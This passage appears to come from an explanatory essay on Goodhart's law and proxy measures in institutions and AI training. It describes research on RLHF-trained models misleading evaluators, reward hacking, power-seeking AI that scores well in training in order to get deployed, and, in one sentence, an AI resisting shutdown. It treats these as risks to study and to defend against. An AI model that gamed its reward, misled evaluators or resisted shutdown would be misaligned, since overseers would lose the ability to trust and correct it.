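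A reader suggested training AI on many measures at once and relying on those that hold up best in new situations. This would help if the measures had different faults, but a hundred satisfaction surveys would still share any fault that comes from asking people how satisfied they are.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the world would stay in the half-controlled state Christiano describes. He thought that if people had AI that was fairly well aligned with their wishes, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, he thought they would lose nearly all control. Someone replied that AI with slightly wrong aims might also aim at the wrong thing when asked to correct those aims, unless people could check its solutions. Shulman's optimism therefore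 depends on how far people can check work they could not have done themselves.

It also matters whether the drift becomes permanent. A society that chases bad measures for fifty years but can still change course loses far less than its whole future. Christiano has since said that power-seeking AI is the main thing that would make the problem permanent. The second half of his post explains how such AI could arise. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well in training, because a good score gets it deployed, so training may select it along with systems that simply do the job. Eventually people could depend on so many of these systems that society could not recover if many stopped cooperating at once.

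Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, questioned this step because the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a general breakdown, and so would have reason to prevent one. Wei Dai answered that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without strong agreement among themselves. The exchange leaves open how likely a breakdown is, but it shows that measurable goals may not be enough to fix the course of the long-run future unless something also stops people from changing their minds.

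### Persuasion and truth-finding since 2019

Researchers can already test Christiano's contrast between persuading people and helping them find the truth. The evidence on persuasion is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which British participants discussed a political issue or a charity by text message with an AI system or a person. The AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. It also raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

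The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted attitude change better than the number of accurate claims did, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

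Among the people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes. The researchers had told the AI to use a strategy that worked well in earlier studies, rather than having it learn to persuade people by trial and error. The results show that AI is good at the measurable task, but not that it became good at it in the way Christiano describes.

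*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closer to testing that. Models trained on a reward that stood in for human approval learned to convince evaluators even when their answers were wrong. The effect was much smaller when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. But training for correctness did not teach the models to explain themselves well, so on reading questions people were often unsure whether to believe them.

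AI can do the second task under the right conditions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, then showed them a debate in which two copies of one AI model defended opposite answers. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time, accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent. The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, could easily have been due to chance.

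Debate was less dependable when AI models were the judges. In one set of tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though the fall may have been due to chance. This matters for Christiano's prediction that people will hand the correction of bad measures to AI, because debate that helps human overseers may not help the AI that replaces them.

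People also need to find out whether an adviser has been right. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 per cent. Those who never saw the answers followed the always-wrong assistant 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one no more often, at 38 per cent.

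Developers can give the truth an advantage when AI systems persuade people. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI told to use only accurate information became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but no worse at arguing people out of them. It still won over some people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. An honest system can also be mistaken. *Beyond Detection* (2025) found that when an AI had judged a claim correctly, its explanations were as persuasive as those of the fact-checking site Snopes. When the AI had judged wrongly, its explanations made readers less accurate, even when shown alongside Snopes's article.

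So the second half of Christiano's contrast is possible for AI, and he was probably right about why it is harder. All these researchers knew the correct answers, so they could score the AI's help. On questions such as whom to vote for, nobody has a set of correct answers to score against, but a company can still measure whether its users were persuaded or pleased.

### When institutions stop needing people

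Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument, about what they call gradual disempowerment. People influence the economy, culture and government partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, even if its leaders don't care about them. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, that reason weakens.

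*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as an extension of Christiano's scenario, but the cause is somewhat different. Christiano worries about AI that pursues the wrong measure, while Kulveit and colleagues think it is enough for AI to be cheaper or better than people at most jobs. They think the problem would remain even if each system were faithful to its designers. For example, national income has been a tolerable proxy for welfare partly because an economy could not grow much without people who were fit to work and able to buy things. An automated economy could grow without such people. This would be extremal failure caused by a change in regime.

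Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes culture and political decisions, which then change the economy. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, especially praises its point that until now a culture that left its members unable to support themselves could not last, and that AI would remove that limit.

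The change could begin while people are still working. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If people in those teams let the AI's values replace their own in their work, and the teams still outcompete other workers because they are faster, important work would drift away from human values even though people were nominally in charge.

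The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without resisting. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, which is why a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore produce protest movements, new laws and conflict before the technology arrives, and countries could develop differently.

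This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, although Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. Christiano allowed for reform movements and for countries that slow down, but he doubted that the movements would know what to aim at or that the countries could slow down without falling behind. Resistance seems likely when people lose their jobs, because they can see what they have lost and whom to blame, but less likely when incomes are rising and people are losing influence over the future.

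### Is survival a good stand-in for a good future?

Christiano's readers disagreed about how bad his scenario would be. One imagined everyone alive having a great life but little control over the future, which would therefore lose more than 99 per cent of its potential value. Others imagined daily life becoming worse than it is now. Humanity could survive for a very long time in either version, so anyone who judged long-term plans only by survival would count both as successes.

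The best-known rule for such plans comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. Survival alone is not enough, because he also counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. In practice people often use survival instead because it is easier to define, much as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its question about AI risk.

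The research organisation Forethought challenged this focus on survival in its "Better Futures" essays (2025). Their central point is that a future can avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of the best one achievable. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100 points, extinction is worth 0, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to a future worth 25 on average. The expected value is then 20 points. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 25, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80. Even raising the value of the surviving future from 25 points to 31.25 would add as much expected value as removing the whole risk.

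Whether Bostrom's rule gives bad advice depends on how much acceptable futures differ in value. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of an acceptable future worth 20 points on average, and another has an 80 per cent chance of one worth 40. If unacceptable futures are worth nothing, the first plan has an expected value of 18 and the second 32, but the rule favours the first. If all acceptable futures were worth about the same, the rule would always pick the better plan. People who think that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe will eventually discover and adopt good values have reason to expect this, but people who think that good futures require getting many separate things right do not.

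A defender of the rule can also argue that a problem's size is a poor guide to what anyone can do about it. Governments know some ways to reduce the risk of a pandemic, such as monitoring for new diseases, but hardly anyone could name a policy that would make the next million years 5 points better. Extinction is also irreversible, while survivors can keep improving their world. This second argument is strong if people can still change course, but weak if early decisions about AI or government become permanent, as they would in the worst version of Christiano's scenario.

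Survival has a further advantage as a proxy, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that extinction would be bad. Anyone who tries to improve the future directly must decide what counts as better, and may end up with a measure such as population or wealth that omits most of what matters. But survival also omits a great deal, and it becomes a worse guide as people pursue it harder. Constant surveillance of everyone might make an engineered pandemic less likely, so a planner who counted only survival would approve of it. If the surveillance also kept the government in power forever, nobody could later correct the planner's mistake.

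## What limits the damage, and at what cost?

Most people who rely on a proxy can change it, check it or pursue it less hard, and which of these helps depends on how the proxy fails. An evaluator whose top charity ranked first partly by luck can shrink her estimates or measure again, and a doctor who suspects that a drug only lowers patients' temperature can run a randomised trial. But none of these remedies would have stopped ambulance staff from rewriting their response times. Even accurate records of waiting times would have left out the eye patients whose follow-up appointments the hospital cancelled.

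### Making a measure harder to game

Keeping a measure secret prevents people from preparing for it. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives tests as the obvious example. Pupils know the subject but not the questions, so they have to study most of the syllabus. Secrecy works only if people understand the goal well enough to pursue it without knowing the measure. Pupils who didn't know the subject of an exam would have little reason to study any subject for it.

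Secret measures also leak, because each round of results gives people clues about them, and a manager whose pay depends on the results has a reason to pass on what she knows. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best when an organisation uses a measure once and then replaces it, as examiners do with exam questions, although writing new ones costs money. Secrecy also reduces trust, because a teacher who loses a bonus under a secret formula cannot tell what to improve or whether the ministry treated her fairly.

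A ministry can publish its measures and still discourage gaming if it chooses at random which one will count. Suppose it has ten measures of a school's work and offers a £5,000 bonus for doing well on the chosen one. A school can game any one measure for £1,000, or it can spend £4,000 on better teaching, which raises all ten. If the ministry announces in advance which measure will count, gaming it earns the school a net £4,000, while better teaching earns only £1,000. If the ministry instead picks the measure at random at the end of the year, a school that games one measure wins the bonus a tenth of the time and loses £500 on average, while better teaching still earns £1,000.

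The lottery can be unfair to a school that improved on nine measures but misses the bonus because of the tenth. It can also discourage real effort. If better teaching raised only five of the ten measures, the school would expect £2,500 on average in return for its £4,000, so it might do nothing.

An official can also decide what to count after seeing what people did. If schools have drilled for the reading test, she can leave it out, and schools that expect this have less reason to drill. But she might also leave out any measure on which her favourite school did badly. Manheim suggests limiting her to dropping measures from a published list, or having someone with no stake in the result decide. Even then, teachers get their feedback late and spend the year unsure what will count.

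None of these methods helps with something that all the measures omit. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't count. Manheim's remedy is diversification, or adding measures. He argues that even a crude one, such as the hours spent on art, reduces the pressure to cancel art lessons. But extra tests don't protect against a school that cheats on tests, and they take time away from lessons.

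Manheim supports these methods with arguments and examples but no trials comparing them, so it is unclear how much gaming each would prevent. The easiest method is to imagine, before launching a measure, how people might game it. An official in Hanoi who had asked himself how to earn the most from the bounty on rat tails might have foreseen that people would breed rats. The risk is that officials then add a rule for every loophole. For example, if a ministry pays teachers for classroom hours, they may neglect planning. If it then prescribes planning hours too, teachers have less freedom to decide what their class needs.

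### Knowing when to stop

When a proxy fails because someone has optimized it too much, the remedy is to optimize it less, but it is hard to know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop optimizing AI systems that learn from a reward.

A hiker wants to get as far north as she can in a fenced field, but her compass may be wrong by up to 30 degrees in either direction. True north is her goal and compass north is the proxy. She follows the compass to the fence, then walks along it in the direction that still takes her towards compass north. The first stretch runs 40 degrees to the right of compass north, so true north is at most 70 degrees from her path and she is still moving north. After the next corner, the fence runs 70 degrees to the right of compass north. True north could now be 100 degrees from her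 path, which would take her slightly south, so she stops.

She can apply this rule without knowing where true north is, because she only needs to work out how far each step takes her towards compass north. This is 0.77 of a step along the first stretch and 0.34 along the second. She stops when it falls below the sine of the largest possible compass error, which is 0.5 for 30 degrees. In the AI version, her position stands for how often the system takes each action in each situation, and the compass error is the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. If that angle is no larger than the designers assume, they will stop before the true reward begins to fall.

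The rule can also stop a system that was still improving. If the compass had been wrong by 30 degrees the other way, true north would have been only 40 degrees from the second stretch, and each step would have taken the hiker 0.77 of a step north. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids for an agent to cross. Stopping early prevented every fall in the true reward, but gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only 19.3 per cent of cases, so in the rest stopping early could only have lost reward.

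Stopping too early may still sacrifice less of the gain than stopping too late. In the earlier illustration of a chatbot that picks the best of its own answers, stopping at 10 answers would have kept 83 per cent of the maximum gain, while continuing to 60,000 would have kept 66 per cent.

The guarantee no longer holds if the designers underestimate the angle. A hiker who believed her compass was accurate to within 10 degrees would have continued along the second stretch, and might have gone south. In the worst case, the system does as badly as it would with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but direct evaluation, such as expert judgement. Designers therefore still have to evaluate the goal itself, though perhaps not at every step.

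Chatbot developers usually rely on a simpler restraint, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says this penalty greatly reduces reward hacking, but also restricts what the chatbot can learn and can make the final result worse. The penalty offers little protection when a reward model makes rare, enormous errors, because a chatbot can exploit them while hardly changing its other answers.

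Managers can reduce pressure by paying people for meeting a fixed standard. A salesperson who gets a bonus for making 50 sales has less reason to bully the fifty-first customer than one who earns commission on every sale. But the standard can also become a target. Manheim recounts that when airlines had to log their crews' hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the legal limit as possible. The limit was meant to prevent exhaustion, but crews may have ended up more tired than before.

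### Choosing at random from the better options

Someone choosing from a ranked list can put less pressure on the proxy by being less selective. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a type of AI system that does this, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions its designers trust, such as the things a person might do and how likely she is to do each. It ranks the actions by the proxy, then picks one at random from, say, the top 10 per cent instead of taking the highest.

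Suppose a person would choose among 1,000 actions with equal probability, and one of them would do £1 million of harm. The expected harm is £1,000. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top-scoring 10 per cent has 100 actions to choose from. If the harmful action is among them, the quantilizer has a 1 in 100 chance of taking it, so the expected harm is £10,000. If the harmful action scores too low to be included, the expected harm is zero. A system that always took the highest-scoring action would do £1 million of harm whenever that action was the harmful one.

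The same limit holds for any number of harmful actions. A quantilizer that selects from the top fraction q cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the trusted distribution)/q

With the top 10 per cent, expected harm rises at most tenfold, and with the top 1 per cent, at most a hundredfold.

This can help people as well as machines. The funder with 10,000 programmes got an average value of 5 from her top ten, because clerical errors had put all ten there. If she had drawn ten at random from her top 1,000, of which 990 were good programmes with accurate estimates, the expected average would have been 9.95. But if her errors had been small and the good programmes had differed in value, a random draw would have missed some of the best ones.

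The tenfold limit is reassuring only if the trusted distribution is fairly safe. It also applies only to a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, if a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row and the quantilizer makes each step ten times as likely, the disaster becomes a thousand times as likely.

The guarantee also assumes that hidden harms matter more than hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if the proxy can underestimate an action's value without limit. People's usual behaviour may be harmless on average only because the unmeasured good of some actions offsets the unmeasured harm of others. If the beneficial actions score badly on the proxy, a quantilizer will discard them and keep the harmful ones. When neither the hidden harm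 nor the hidden benefit has a limit, only plain imitation of people keeps any guarantee.

Carey tried quantilizers on three computer games, using recordings of people playing them. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximised this reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, although Carey writes in the abstract that they outperformed the baselines. With the hopping robot, the quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent did much better than imitation, while the less selective ones hardly improved on it. Carey had only 380 recordings of the pinball game, so a quantilizer that imitated the top 1 per cent had about four to learn from. A more selective quantilizer therefore needs many more examples of behaviour that people already trust.

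### Replacing the proxy or adding others

Pursuing a proxy less hard reduces the harm to whatever it omits, but the proxy still omits it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, under their compactness condition, that someone who keeps changing the proxy can reach the best achievable state. At each stage, she moves resources from the feature where they currently do the least good to the one where they do the most, and holds everything else constant. At the English eye hospital, this would have meant moving surgeons' hours to follow-up appointments once an hour there prevented more blindness than an hour spent on new patients.

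Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and how much each contributes to the goal, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. If the hospital had known how much blindness each hour prevented, it would have had little need for a target for new appointments.

He considers a less demanding approach more plausible for public policy. A government would pursue the best proxy it could find until things started to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. It would only need to know whether life was improving, not by how much or why. But even that can be hard to tell when the harm is slow to appear or could have other causes, and a ministry may have legal reasons to carry on. An AI system might also resist being switched off, though Neth thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than finding the ideal proxy for every situation.

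AI developers have tried changing the proxy automatically. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that uses information from inside the chatbot to adapt during training, so that the chatbot cannot keep exploiting the same pattern. This may correct a mistake the chatbot has begun to exploit, but it would not reveal a harm that everyone who judged the answers had missed.

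Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, because an answer that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging helps. The average is closer to the true reward than a single model is, and the closer a reward model is to the true reward, the more of the apparent gains from optimizing for its score are real.

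How much averaging several models helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 10, of which 9 is its own and 1 comes from a mistake all the models share. Averaging ten models reduces the first part to 0.9 but leaves the second at 1, so the total falls from 10 to 1.9. With a thousand models it would still be slightly above 1. Strong pressure on a chatbot to score well will then favor answers that exploit the shared mistake.

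*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a possible example of this. A small model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average of four models' judgments of its solutions, including its own. The average was a smoother signal than one model's judgment, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. All four judges were small models, so stronger ones might have stayed reliable for longer.

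A more cautious method takes account of disagreement between reward models. If three models score one answer at 9, 9 and 2 and another at 6, 6 and 6, the average favours the first answer, but a developer who uses the lowest score will choose the second. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which cautious combinations substantially reduced overoptimisation, especially when the human judgements used in training were noisy. They do not eliminate it, even when the models had different early training, because some failures occur in every model. The drawback of caution is that the developer will reject a good answer when one model wrongly gives it a low score.

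Running several large models takes more computing than running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less computing because the models share most of their parts, but this sharing seems likely to increase the number of mistakes they have in common.

### When the check becomes the next target

The household surveys that exposed the inflated vaccination counts were useful because no government earned money from their results. AI developers can similarly score a chatbot with a second reward model that they did not use to train it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two models' scores shows how far the chatbot has exploited the quirks of the model it was trained on. But if both reward models were trained on the same people's choices, the gap will not show the faults those people overlooked.

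A held-out test loses some of its value each time someone uses it to make a choice, because of the optimizer's curse. If a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that scores highest on a held-out test whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, that version's score will be nearly 4 points too high on average.

When people attach rewards to a check, the loss can be much greater. Manheim describes a phonics check for English schoolchildren in Year 1, aged five or six. Its designers had validated it as a way to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to hold teachers and schools accountable. If a teacher coaches a struggling child to pass, the school's figures improve but nobody learns that the child needs help.

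Doctors can face the same pressure even when they are trying to help. In Manheim's example, an American insurer pays for treatment of panic disorder but not generalised anxiety disorder. A doctor whose patient has generalised anxiety disorder and cannot afford treatment may record panic disorder instead. The patient gets treatment, but the records will mislead anyone who later uses them to study how common the two conditions are.

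Audits are useful against false records, and they can deter fraud even if auditors don't check everything. Suppose a clinic earns £10 for each false entry, and auditors examine one entry in 20. If the clinic has to repay the money for each false entry they find, an additional fine of more than £190 makes cheating unprofitable on average. But a nurse who ticked the wrong box by mistake could face the same fine. Auditing records also cannot reveal what the records were never meant to include, such as patients who stopped getting appointments.

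A check is most trustworthy when nothing depends on it, but nobody will keep paying for information they never use. One solution is to use the check to judge the measure rather than the people being measured. For example, Gavi could suspend a scheme if its figures disagreed with the surveys, but not pay any government for a good survey result. Health ministries would lose money if the scheme ended, so they would still have some reason to influence the surveys, but much less than if they earned 20 dollars for each extra child in a survey.

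### Judging without a number

Some work is so hard to measure that people may do better without a target. Manheim cites research by Rasul and colleagues that found autonomy makes a civil service more effective, and he considers autonomy incompatible with extensive measurement. He also warns that rewarding people for a score can attract the wrong people and discourage those who would have done the work for its own sake.

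A person who knows the work can notice things that no target covers. Programmers who rate one another, for example, will not be impressed by a colleague who writes code quickly and leaves others to repair it. But rating colleagues takes time they could have spent programming. It also rewards flattery, and if only a few people can get a bonus, colleagues have a reason to disparage one another.

A donor can give an unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit. A charity that distributes bed nets could then pay staff to find out why families leave the nets in their packaging, without worrying about its overhead ratio. But the donor gives up a way to catch waste, and she still has to decide whom to support and whether to renew the grant. If she has never seen the charity's work, she may rely on how well its director writes or whether they have friends in common. Those are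 proxies too, and they are likely to disadvantage small charities run by people she will never meet.

Measurement was partly meant to correct this kind of bias. Suppose a school has 20 struggling pupils, ten noisy and ten quiet. The head teacher notices nine of the noisy ones and one of the quiet ones, while a test identifies five of each. Both find ten pupils, but using the test raises a quiet pupil's chance of getting help from one in ten to one in two.

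Asking more people may not correct the bias. Reviewers' separate errors tend to cancel out, but the biases they share do not, and sets of reward models have the same weakness. Three teachers who all mistake silence for understanding will overlook the quiet pupils, and they will be more confident in their judgment than one teacher would be.

Judgement and measurement can correct each other if the stakes stay low. Manheim suggests using performance figures not to award bonuses but to see who is doing well and who is falling behind, so that the first group can help the second. The school could likewise give the test without ranking anyone by it. The head would then learn which pupils she tends to overlook, and teachers would have little reason to drill pupils for the test.
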